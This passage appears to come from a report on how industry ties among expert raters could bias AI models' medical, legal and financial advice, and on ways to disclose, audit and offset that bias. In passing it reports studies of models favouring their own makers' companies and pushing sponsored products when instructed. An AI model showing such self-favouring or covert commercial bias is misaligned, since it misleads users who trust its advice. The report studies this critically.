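A patient who asks a chatbot about warfarin will never learn that one of the raters who helped train it took speaking fees from a drug maker, so disclosure can't warn the patient to discount the answer. Such a warning might have little effect anyway. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a Cleveland Clinic trial of about 1,900 patients, some of whom received a letter before their appointment about their doctor's financial ties to industry. Most who received it remembered the information, but their trust in their doctor was no lower than that of patients who had received an ordinary letter.

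Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people more likely to follow biased advice. On a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, a man offered passengers $5 for completing a survey, or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. That rose to 42% when he added that he would earn a bonus if they chose it, although they trusted him less. Many didn't want to insult him or cost him his bonus. A chatbot's users never meet its raters, so they don't feel this pressure.

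The lab would read the disclosure and could mistake it for a sign of expertise. Sah and colleagues studied consultations between surgeons and men with prostate cancer. Among patients whose surgeon admitted a bias toward surgery, 71% had an operation, compared with 26% of the others. In a randomised version with an actor as the surgeon, the figures were 74% and 65%, and participants took the admission as a sign of expertise. A project manager who learns that a cardiologist ran the trial of drug X might similarly assign her more questions about the drug.

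Disclosure could still deter some conflicts, though probably fewer than in the experiments. Sah notes that people are more likely to refuse a conflict if they already know they will have to disclose it. But the cardiologist may have taken her speaking fees years before a recruiter contacted her, and she is unlikely to give them up for a few hours of rating a week. Open Payments also lists them already. A private form is closer to the laws in Maine and West Virginia than to a public database. A lab could publish its raters' ties, but that would reveal to drug companies who was judging their products. Disclosure is more likely to deter conflicts on individual questions. A rater who has to declare a tie before grading an answer about drug X may prefer to swap the question for another if swapping doesn't reduce her pay.

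A disclosure form could also remind raters of their professional duties. Sah attributes the improvement among practising advisers to this kind of reminder. A form that experts fill in when they join would probably have little effect on an answer they grade six months later, so the lab would do better to ask just before a batch of relevant questions. A lawyer who defends insurance companies and reads "put your client first" may think of the insurers, so the reminder would have to specify the policyholder who will read the answer. No one has tested such a reminder on expert raters.

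The two mechanisms from the coin-jar experiment could also affect experts who train AI models. A cardiologist who has declared her fees may feel free to follow her preference because she assumes the lab will correct for it. If she expects the lab to give her judgments less weight, she has a reason to exaggerate them. In preference comparisons, she could pick drug X every time instead of most of the time. Rubrics leave more room to exaggerate, since she could give "names drug X as the first choice" a weight of 10 instead of 5.

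The most dependable benefit of disclosure is that the lab learns about its raters' ties. It can then choose who sees which questions and check the ratings for patterns of bias (the next section explains how). For these purposes, the disclosure form should ask for the names of companies and clients, the kind of tie, the amounts and the dates, for at least the past three years.

Even a detailed form would not be enough without a check against other records. In the brand-name example, raters paid by the manufacturer make 20% of the comparisons, and the chatbot recommends the brand-name drug 69% of the time. Suppose the lab removes every rater who admits to a payment, but paid raters disclose as rarely as the pelvic mesh authors, among whom only 28 of the 149 with payments declared a conflict. Paid raters would still make about 17% of the comparisons, and the chatbot would still recommend the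 brand-name drug 59% of the time.

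## How to detect conflict-driven bias in expert ratings

A lab that knows which companies pay its raters can look for the effect of those payments in the ratings. Ordinary quality checks are poorly suited to this because they pick out raters who are careless, inconsistent or unusually strict, and a cardiologist who favours a drug made by a company that pays them may be none of these.

### What 60,896 grades reveal

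OpenAI has published doctors' grades from HealthBench, with a code in place of each doctor's name. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 grades, in which 186 doctors judged whether AI answers met particular criteria. Usually two doctors graded each case, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. To find out where the variation came from, the researchers fitted this model, in which a grade is 1 if the answer met the criterion and 0 if it did not:

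grade = overall average + doctor's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between doctors | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Differences between criteria | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The remainder contains everything specific to one doctor's grading of one case, including careless errors. Seven doctors graded unusually, but removing their grades lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

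These results don't show that the doctors were free of conflict-driven bias. The 34 criteria were general, such as whether an answer asks for missing information or refers an emergency, so a doctor with ties to a drug company would have little chance to favour its product when applying them. Other tests give more opportunity for such favouritism. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case, and many of these name particular drugs and doses.

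Even with criteria like those, a bias toward one company's product would mostly end up in the remainder, because the figure for doctors measures how lenient each one is across all their grades. Suppose that a fifth of raters have ties to a company and are 35 percentage points more likely to favour its drug, as in the brand-name example, but only one item in 100 mentions the drug. Each tied rater's overall average would move by about a third of a percentage point. The bias would make up about 0.1% of the total variance, but it could still greatly change what a model says about that drug.

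A bias that all the doctors shared would not appear as variance. If all 186 were too ready to credit the advice to see a doctor, they would agree with each other, and the only effect would be a higher overall average.

The published data can't settle the question, because nobody outside OpenAI can match the doctors' codes to their payments. No doctor graded the same case twice, so we also can't separate a doctor's settled preferences from momentary ones. Momentary preferences may matter a lot. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who read the same slide twice agreed with themselves only 53% of the time on one borderline diagnosis.

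### Consistent differences without a financial motive

The three psychiatrists who rated answers for Jafari and colleagues differed much more consistently. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 for boundaries and disclaimers, including 163 of the 170 answers that another rater gave a 4.

In an interview, the strict psychiatrist said an answer deserved a high mark only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Nothing in the study suggests that money played a part.

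Some of the HealthBench doctors may have differed in the same way. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for doctors being stricter on some criteria than on others, these differences accounted for about half of the variation they had first attributed to the criteria.

A search for outliers would flag the strict psychiatrist and probably miss the cardiologist. The monitoring scheme that Liu and colleagues propose would probably miss the cardiologist too. It catches people who choose at random by checking whether raters agree with their own earlier choices, but a rater who picks drug X every time is consistent. A lab needs to test whether raters judge differently when their ratings could benefit a company that pays them.

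### Matching ties to ratings

Researchers have run this kind of test on sports judges, looking at shared nationality instead of company ties. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018) examined the marks individual judges gave gymnasts from their own country and found that some judges had a national bias two to three times as large as the normal judging error.

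To run a similar audit, a lab would first match its raters to payment registers. It would look up American doctors in Open Payments and record who paid them, how much, when and for what. The lab should repeat the match after each data release and add any ties that raters declare themselves.

Next, someone who doesn't know the raters' ties should flag every answer or criterion that favours a particular company's product, even if it doesn't name the product, such as "recommends a newer blood thinner". The lab should flag rival products too. *Judging the Judges* (2018) describes research on the 1984 Olympics, where gymnastics judges tended to give higher scores to athletes from their own country and penalise close competitors from others. A cardiologist with ties to the maker of drug X could likewise mark down answers that recommend the drug's main competitor, and an audit that searched only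 for drug X would miss this.

A lab can compare how raters with and without conflicts of interest rate the same items. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) similarly compared members of groups targeted by hateful posts with other people who rated the same posts. Members of the targeted groups had a mild tendency to see more hate, though this didn't hold for every group.

It isn't enough to compare the two sets of raters on answers about the company's product, because raters with ties may be more lenient about everything. These invented pass rates show the difference:

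| | Answers favouring the company's drug | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with ties | 60% | 55% |
| Raters without ties | 45% | 50% |
| Gap | 15 points | 5 points |

Of the 15-point gap, 5 points are general leniency. The other 10 are the rater-by-item effect, which statisticians call an interaction. With many raters and items, the lab can estimate it with a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b + γ × T

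Here p is the chance that a given rater passes a given answer, a measures how good raters generally find that answer, and b measures how lenient that rater is. T is 1 if the answer favours a company that pays the rater, −1 if it favours that company's rival, and 0 otherwise. If γ (gamma) is zero, ties make no difference. If γ is 0.4, a rater who would otherwise pass an answer 45% of the time passes it 55% of the time when it favours a paying company. The jump from 45% to 80% in the brand-name example would require a γ of about 1.6. The same formula works for preference comparisons, with p as the chance of choosing the brand-name answer and b as the rater's general liking for brand-name drugs.

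Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a model of this type in *Rating the Raters* to study how nine AI models rated hateful comments about 14 groups of people. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall strictness predicted. All nine, for example, more readily rated comments about Muslims as hateful, which their overall strictness scores alone would not have shown.

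The regression gives a fair comparison only if the lab assigns answers to raters at random. Some recruiters let raters choose their tasks, and doctors with ties to a company might choose the answers about its drug that they like best. Each answer also needs enough raters. If each answer has two raters and a fifth of the pool has ties, only 32% of answers would have one rater with a tie and one without.

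A positive γ shows that raters with ties judge these items differently, but not that they are wrong. Someone would still have to check the disputed answers against the evidence.

### How many ratings an audit needs

Suppose a lab accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. If raters without ties choose the brand-name answer with frequency p₁ and raters with ties choose it with frequency p₂, each group must supply about this many independent ratings:

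7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies the formula to differences of several sizes, including two from the multiple sclerosis study.

| Assumed effect of a tie | Without ties | With ties | Ratings needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name example | 45% | 80% | 26 |
| Speaking fees, multiple sclerosis drugs | 45% | 69% | 63 |
| Ten-point gap | 45% | 55% | 390 |
| Any payment, multiple sclerosis drugs | 45% | 51% | 1,100 |

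Ratings by the same person are not fully independent, because raters with ties may differ in how strongly they lean. If each rater supplies 20 ratings with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the lab needs 2.9 times as many ratings as it would if they were independent. Detecting a ten-point gap would then take about 1,130 ratings from 57 raters in each group. At one minute per comparison and $150 an hour, the ratings would cost less than $6,000 in total. An audit for a common drug is therefore cheap compared with most of what a lab spends on experts, but it is impossible for a rare disease with five available specialists because there are too few raters.

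A lab that tests 100 companies separately at the 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms, even if none of the companies has any influence on the ratings. It can reduce this risk by first estimating a single γ for all companies together, then applying a stricter standard of proof when looking for differences between them.

Two corrections for multiple testing are common. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. With 100 tests, the strongest result must have a p-value below 0.05/100, the next below 0.05/99, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It compares the strongest result with 0.05/100, the next with 2 × 0.05/100, and so on, then flags everything up to the last result that passes. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for deciding which companies' products to look at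 more closely, but Holm's method is safer if someone might lose work because of a flag. At the strictest threshold, 0.05/100, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 925 independent ratings per group, compared with 390 for a single test at 0.05.

### Planted pairs

Real answers about drug X differ from other answers in many ways besides naming the drug, so a lab can't easily tell which difference affected an expert's ratings. The lab can avoid this problem by writing pairs of answers that differ in a single feature and mixing them with ordinary tasks.

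| Raters | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Brand name or generic name | The drug, dose and warnings |
| Financial advisers | Commission or flat fee | The investment, service and total cost |
| Lawyers | With or without "consult a lawyer" | The explanation of the law |

Each rater should see either the brand-name or the generic version, chosen at random, because anyone who saw both would recognise the test. If doctors paid by the manufacturer grade the brand-name version higher than the generic one by a wider margin than other doctors do, the drug's medical merits can't explain the difference.

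Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, ran a similar experiment on AI models, which shows how hard it is to change only the brand. Four models ranked five product pages, and the researchers changed only the names on one page. Its average rank fell from 3.21 with its real brand and product names to 3.65 with invented ones. But when the researchers removed the names, the models still guessed the brand correctly 38% of the time. A cardiologist could probably recognise drug X from its dosing schedule. Putting a rival's name on the same text would make it medically false. A lab could instead compare two different drugs, but it would need doctors with no ties to either manufacturer to confirm that the evidence favours neither.

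Doctors grading for HealthBench disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but in only 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. This suggests that planted questions can be about close medical decisions without producing too much random disagreement, if they contain all the facts a doctor would want.

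Planted pairs can also reveal a preference that everyone in a pool shares. Suppose a question concerns a simple court form with clear instructions. If nearly all the lawyers grade the version of the answer that ends with "consult a lawyer" higher, the lab has measured their preference, but it still needs outside evidence on whether people do better with a lawyer's help.

A lab could use the same pairs to trace a reward model's bias back to particular ratings. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 15,000 preference comparisons increased or reduced a reward model's errors on a small set of trusted comparisons. They had reversed some labels to favour longer or more flattering answers, and their method was better at detecting these than the alternatives they tried, including asking GPT-4o. They also applied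 the method to the original data, and human annotators judged 47 of 100 comparisons it flagged to be mislabelled.

If the trusted comparisons were planted pairs, the method could show which raters' choices had pushed the reward model toward a brand, even if the lab knew nothing about the raters' ties to it. But the trusted comparisons must be free of bias. If lawyers wrote them and they all overvalued referrals, the method might flag the raters who didn't.

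### Product preferences in trained models

A lab can run the same swaps on a finished model by changing the brand in a question or a source and seeing whether the advice changes. In one such test, reported in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real and nine were invented, and the models recommended the real one in all 670 trials.

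In finance, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Your AI, Not Your View* that most models preferred shares in large companies and contrarian strategies, which bet against recent market trends. The models often kept their first judgment when shown evidence against it. Other studies, reviewed in *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), found that preferences, such as those between industries, varied from model to model.

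*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant study for medicine, tested 41 models on 19 mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. When the models named the antidepressant sertraline, they included its best-known brand name, Zoloft, in 17% of answers to clinicians and 35% of answers to patients. For lisdexamfetamine, sold as Vyvanse, the figures were 67% and 85%. The models also recommended the apps Headspace and Calm in every case, including one about ordinary stress.

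Advice to consult a professional appeared in 95% of the models' answers to patients and relatives, compared with 66% of their answers to clinicians. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to patients almost never included a statement that it wasn't a doctor, but almost always included advice to consult a professional. The decline in medical disclaimers is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped referring people to professionals.

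None of these studies can show that expert raters caused the preferences. A model is trained on far more text about famous brands than obscure ones before any expert rates its answers. Flathers and colleagues point out that the models' use of brand names with patients could result from marketing, or simply from adopting everyday language.

A reward model learns directly from ratings, but even its preferences may come from something other than the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, one model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the other to versions of "Freedom". The ratings can't explain the difference,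 because they were the same for both models.

Instructions can also create a preference after training has ended. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models instructed to persuade customers used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored products 96 percentage points more often than for others. Without those instructions, they described both kinds of product alike. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured the companies that had made them. When researchers told the models they were a fictional model called Kingo, they favoured Kingo's fictional maker instead.

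A lab can narrow down the cause of a preference by running the swaps before and after training on expert ratings. If the preference appears only afterwards, it must come from that training. To find out whether conflicted raters produced it, the lab would have to train another copy without their ratings.

### Paying raters to predict one another

Peer prediction is a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. A rater's pay depends on how well their report predicts another rater's report on the same item. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005, according to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014).

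Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and each doctor judges an answer correctly 80% of the time. If one doctor thinks an answer is good, the chance that a second doctor agrees is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the first doctor thinks it is bad, the chance that the second thinks it is good is 32%. The scheme converts the first doctor's report into one of these two predictions, compares it with the second doctor's report, and sets a penalty equal to the square of the error. If the second doctor reports honestly, a first doctor who thinks the answer is good expects a penalty of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for calling it bad, and so does better by being honest.

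Peer prediction could discourage one doctor from favouring drug X if the doctor's colleagues have no tie to the drug. It would not work if they shared the bias. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains that each person's reward depends only on their own report and their peers' reports. If most lawyers approve of any answer that ends with "consult a lawyer", a lawyer can predict their reports well by doing the same. A lawyer who thinks the advice is unnecessary and says so will earn less, so peer prediction would pay lawyers to maintain the bias.

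More sophisticated versions measure how much information one rater's reports contain about another's, so raters can't earn money by approving everything. They could still earn it by approving only the answers that recommend a lawyer, because that pattern would match their peers' reports.

The theory also relies on assumptions that may not hold for experts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the basic version, in which all raters start with the same beliefs and each sees one imperfect signal of the truth. The psychiatrists did not fit this description because they disagreed about what a good answer was. The standard theory also assumes that raters care only about their pay from the scheme, not about how anyone will use their reports. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) adds that raters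 may earn as much or more by coordinating on something other than the truth. Finally, a cardiologist who sincerely prefers drug X is already reporting honestly, so rewarding honesty would not change the rating.

### Missing records, privacy and false accusations

The matching audit works best for American doctors because payments to them are the best documented. In many other countries, payments to doctors are hard to trace. For brokers, a lab would have to rely on the employers listed in FINRA's register. Court records show which clients a trial lawyer has represented, but not whom a lawyer has advised privately.

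When records of ties are missing, some raters with ties end up in the comparison group, which makes real differences look smaller. If 30% of the raters a lab classes as having no ties actually have one, a true gap of ten points would appear as seven. The lab would then need about 800 independent ratings per group to detect it, instead of 390. Finding no gap among lawyers or foreign doctors, where records are often missing, would therefore be weak evidence that ties don't affect ratings.

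An audit also creates a sensitive record that links experts' outside income to their judgments. A drug company that obtained it would learn which doctors had marked down its products. One team could match income to ratings and give the analysts data with codes instead of names, but codes offer little protection in a field with five specialists. Raters should know about the audit before they start, although they need not know which items are planted.

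Accusing individual raters is riskier than estimating an average effect. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges* found average national biases of −0.12 for Dutch judges and 0.71 for South Korean ones in men's events, but both countries had good and bad judges. A lab that found an average bias among doctors paid by one company could not assume that every one of them was biased. Few raters will grade 390 answers about a single company's products, so most individual tests would have little statistical power.

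Even a good test of individual raters would flag many innocent people. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 raters, of whom 50 favour a company that pays them. A test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 40 of those 50 and about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the flagged raters would be innocent. Before a lab acts on such a result (the next section covers the options), it should test the flagged raters again on new items and ask them to explain their grades, as Jafari's team did with the psychiatrists.

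## Ways to reduce or offset the bias

If an audit shows that some raters lean toward companies that pay them, a lab can stop giving those raters questions about the companies' products. It can also change how it assigns and pays for ratings, who writes the rubrics, or how it combines the scores. Other fields have tried most of these remedies, with mixed results. No one has published a test of any of them on expert raters with known ties to companies.

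### Exclusion and recusal

The organisations that write medical guidelines have the most detailed rules. In 2015 the Guidelines International Network, a worldwide association of these organisations, published nine principles for handling conflicts of interest. Under these principles, panels should avoid members with direct financial conflicts wherever possible, and the chair should have none. An expert with a conflict may still join the discussion, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide whether the panel recommends a treatment, or how strongly.

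NICE's policy (2018, last revised in November 2025) gives staff three options when an adviser declares an interest. The adviser can take part fully, answer questions without helping to decide, or stay out. The choice depends mostly on whether the interest relates to the product under discussion or to one of its competitors. A cardiologist paid to speak about a blood thinner would normally leave while a committee discussed blood thinners and return for the next item. If her interests were likely to keep her out of more than half the discussions, NICE would not appoint her.

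WHO, the United Nations health agency, doesn't let outside experts start work on a guideline until it has assessed their declared interests. Experts with a conflict on one part of the guideline stay away when the group considers that part and don't see the documents for it.

Recusal suits rating work better than committee work. A committee member who leaves the room may already have influenced colleagues, whereas raters mostly work alone. A lab's software can also give a cardiologist with a conflict a different question, so she loses no pay. This makes it practical to recuse raters even over small payments, which is reasonable because cheap meals from drug companies have been linked to doctors' prescribing.

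If a lab can't recuse every rater with a tie, it could start by recusing those whose ties are all to one side. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* found a clear bias only among advisers with such one-sided ties. Recusing these raters would help little with the warfarin question, because warfarin itself gets little marketing.

### How often guideline bodies keep their rules

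Many conflict-of-interest policies require disclosure but don't explain how to manage a conflict. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* (Xun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 54 conflict policies from guideline manuals. All of them required people to disclose their interests, but only 19 defined a conflict of interest and only 35 covered how to manage one.

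Organisations also break their own rules. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, asked 60 organisations about their procedures and compared the answers with guidelines posted in 2012. Of the 41 organisations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline on which most members disclosed company ties. Some of these may not have been breaches, since an organisation can decide that a tie is too minor to be a conflict. Some of the rules may also have been introduced after the guidelines were posted, since the survey took place roughly one to two years later. Only 15 of the 60 organisations had a procedure for dealing with violations.

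Public scrutiny may improve enforcement. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes the most widely used cancer guidelines, bars panellists who accept more than $20,000 a year from one company or $50,000 in total, not counting research funding, meals or travel. In *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest*, Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2024) checked panellists against Open Payments and found that about 3% to 6% exceeded the limits each year before 2020. In 2014 and 2015, more than 80% of those over the limits stayed on for at least another year. Aaron Mitchell, one of Saririan's co-authors, and two colleagues published evidence of such breaches in 2016. From 2017 to 2020, fewer than half of those over the limits stayed on. Among panellists within the limits, nearly 90% stayed in both periods.

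The network says that about half of the apparent breaches come from incorrect or misleading entries in Open Payments. A lab that checks raters against the database should therefore let them contest an entry before it excludes anyone.

Some evidence links stricter policies to different recommendations. Campsall's team counted how many of 18 recommended procedures each organisation had, such as conflict-free chairs or recusal from votes. With each additional procedure, guidelines had 9% fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32% more against them. However, the organisations covered different diseases, and those with many procedures may have been more cautious to begin with. Fewer favourable recommendations are also an improvement only if the products didn't deserve them.

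### When exclusion does more harm than good

Excluding raters removes their bias but also leaves fewer ratings to average. An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose 30% of raters score an answer 0.2 points too high, and a single rating has a random error of 0.5 points (its standard deviation). If the lab keeps everyone, the average is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points too high. The total error is the square root of the average squared error used earlier to compare specialists with generalists:

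total error = √(bias² + 0.5² / number of raters)

| Raters in the pool | Keep everyone | Drop the 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.189 |
| 30 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.060 |

Excluding the conflicted raters reduces the error by almost a quarter in the pool of 100, but it makes the ratings worse in the pool of 10, because losing three raters adds more random error than the bias it removes. The pool size at which exclusion starts to help depends heavily on the size of the bias. If the conflicted raters scored the answer 0.5 points too high, exclusion would improve the ratings in any pool of about five or more.

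The calculation assumes that the lab doesn't replace the raters it drops. With ten raters without ties, the error would fall to 0.158, lower than for either option in the table. The strongest objection to exclusion is that replacements without ties don't exist or know less.

### The supply of untied experts

A study for the Food and Drug Administration gives the objection some support. The consulting firm Eastern Research Group examined 16 of the agency's advisory committees and found that more experienced members were more likely to need waivers for financial conflicts, according to FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable*. But the members with the most expertise didn't have the largest financial interests. FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reported that several public interest groups reanalysed the study and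 told the agency it could easily find qualified people without conflicts.

The effects of restricting conflicts of interest support both sides of the argument. Several studies in the review by Gentilini and colleagues suggest that conflicts among voting members became less common after Congress tightened the rules in 2007. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* found that average expertise dropped sharply after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. The same paper found little significant evidence that members had been voting in their financial interests, so the committees may have lost expertise for little benefit. On the agency's vaccine committee, the rate of conflicts fell from 11% to zero, according to PharmaVoice, so at least one specialised committee can operate without conflicted members.

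Common specialties seem to have plenty of doctors with little or no company funding. Saririan and colleagues cite earlier research that found oncologists at the same career stage and the same institutions as the cancer network's panellists who received much less money from companies. Even in cardiology, where 82% of the doctors in one study received a payment in 2022, the other 18% came to about 4,800 people, and a rating project might need a hundred of them.

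Bindslev and colleagues argue that speaking for a company or sitting on its advisory board serves no academic purpose, so experts could decline such work. The argument is weaker for research funding, because doctors learn about a drug by running its trials. But most questions patients ask a chatbot don't require that knowledge.

Small specialties may have too few experts to exclude everyone with a conflict. *New drug regulations in France* warns that the country has few experts in ophthalmology and rare diseases. It also describes a case in which an agency acted on conflicts late. In 2011 the head of the French medicines agency refused to publish a working group's advice on respiratory infections because several members had conflicts of interest involving drug companies. Almost 40 experts resigned from the group, which delayed the update of recommendations from 2005. A lab that set its conflict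 rules before hiring experts would at least avoid discarding finished work.

In fields with very few experts, NICE can invite someone with a conflict to give evidence as a witness, while others make the decision. In a rating project, the cardiologist could explain the trial of drug X to a group of doctors without conflicts and answer their questions. Those doctors would then grade the model's answers. She could still influence them through what she chose to mention, so the lab should also give them the published results.

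### Assignment, pay and re-checks

A lab can also keep the same raters and change their incentives. The best experiment on this comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where factories with a high potential for pollution must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The state could already strip dishonest auditors of their licences, and it barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factories still chose and paid their auditors, and could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. At such prices, some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

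Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on a randomly chosen half of 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the costs and left a modest profit. Engineers from independent agencies visited without warning to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

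Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The results held when the researchers compared reports that the same auditor wrote under both systems during the same period. The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to see the real figures. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

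Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

If an outside body assigned graders at random and paid them from a central fund that labs contributed to, graders who hope to be rehired would gain little by rating any one lab's model too generously. The fund would do nothing about a cardiologist's speaking fees from a drug company, because the company isn't paying for her ratings.

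The other parts of the Gujarat system are easier to copy. Random assignment would stop doctors from choosing questions about a favourite drug and project managers from choosing raters whose views they like. Raters without conflicts of interest could re-grade one answer in five without notice. At one minute per comparison and $150 an hour, 10,000 comparisons cost $25,000, and re-checking a fifth of them would add $5,000.

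The comparison with Gujarat is also weakest on re-checks. An engineer can measure what comes out of a chimney, but a re-check by other doctors only shows whether they agree with the first. Paying for accuracy would then mean paying for agreement, which is also the weakness of peer prediction. The auditors in Gujarat also knew, or could easily have found out, that their reports were false. A cardiologist who sincerely prefers drug X can't correct her ratings in the same way.

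Some evidence on who should pay for judgments comes from finance. Duflo's team cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

In 2003, American regulators tried to stop pay from influencing stock analysts' judgment. Analysts at large banks had been recommending shares in companies that the banks wanted as clients, and some analysts' bonuses depended on that business. In a settlement of about $1.4 billion, ten banks agreed to separate research from investment banking and to stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue. Kadan and colleagues later found that analysts whose banks had ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, although they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations.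 Other new rules took effect at about the same time, so the change in pay may not fully explain the improvement.

A lab could follow the same principle by separating the staff who choose and assess expert raters from those who negotiate partnerships or sell advertising. This would cost little but would address only the lab's influence on raters, not the raters' outside ties.

### Who should write the rubrics

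The people who write rubrics should face the strictest conflict-of-interest rules, because each criterion applies to many answers. Guideline bodies likewise scrutinize the chair most closely. At NICE, a cardiologist with a portfolio of research and publications on heart failure could not chair a guideline on acute heart failure. NICE appoints chairs mainly for their skill in running a group and relies on other members for specialist knowledge.

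Elsewhere, the chair often has the most ties. *Pharmaceutical industry payments to authors of neurology clinical practice guidelines in Japan* examined ten guidelines and found that companies had paid all ten chairs. Chairs and their deputies received an average of $118,450 over five years, compared with $44,593 for the other authors. This is probably because companies and medical societies both want the best-known people.

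Bindslev and colleagues recommend that panels include more methodologists, who specialise in judging the quality of studies. Methodologists rarely have company ties and often have no fixed opinion about a treatment. But a methodologist may not know that elderly patients often forget the second daily dose of a drug, so panels still need doctors who treat such patients.

For the warfarin question, a lab could add a family doctor and a pharmacist to the panel. For questions about leases, it could add a housing adviser who isn't a lawyer and tenants who have been through an eviction. The study of Medicare's fee committee showed that people with different job titles can still earn money the same way, so the lab should check what each member stands to gain.

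Patients and clients can have conflicts too. Researchers at Mass General Brigham reviewed 161 meetings of the Food and Drug Administration's drug committees and found that 43% of public speakers reported a conflict of interest. Most speakers supported approval, especially those who had a conflict or personal experience of the drug. NICE requires patient experts to declare their own interests and those of the organisation that nominated them. A lab could do the same and recruit some patients without going through a charity.

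#### Evidence and values

Patients have the most to contribute when a question is about values. Evidence can show how many strokes and serious bleeds patients have on each drug, but whether a slightly lower risk or an end to regular blood tests is worth a higher price depends on what the patient cares about. A cardiologist has no special authority on the second question, but she can easily answer both at once when she writes a grading criterion such as "names drug X as the first choice".

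Guideline panels that use the GRADE system, which more than 110 organisations have endorsed, judge the evidence separately from deciding what to recommend. A panel first rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, then decides whether its recommendation is strong or weak. Lima and colleagues explain that a strong recommendation means nearly all well-informed patients would make the same choice, while a weak one means most would, but a minority with different values would not. They regard a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence as a warning sign, except in special cases such as life-threatening conditions.

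Rubric writers could adopt the same distinction. A criterion could reward the recommended treatment when the recommendation is strong, but should reward an answer that explains the choice between treatments when it is weak. In the warfarin rubric, "names drug X as the first choice" might become "compares the risk of stroke and bleeding, the cost and the need for blood tests, and asks which matters most to the patient". Drug X's maker would benefit much less from the new criterion.

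According to *Cardiovascular guidelines*, the American Cancer Society also has different people write its guidelines from those who provide specialist input and review the evidence. An AI lab could ask specialists to list the relevant facts and studies, then have a group without conflicts of interest write and weight the criteria.

#### Citing evidence for each criterion

A lab could also require a source for every criterion that favours a product. A reviewer could then check the source and identify criteria that rest only on one expert's preference. The requirement would work best if the source were a trial or a systematic review, because guidelines may reflect their writers' biases.

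Guidelines also go out of date. The European Society of Cardiology's 2021 guideline did not recommend drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors for one common type of heart failure. Trials published shortly after the guideline's deadline showed that the drugs reduce hospital admissions among these patients, but the guideline still had not changed in February 2023. A rubric based on it would have penalised answers that took the new evidence into account. Each criterion therefore needs a review date as well as a source.

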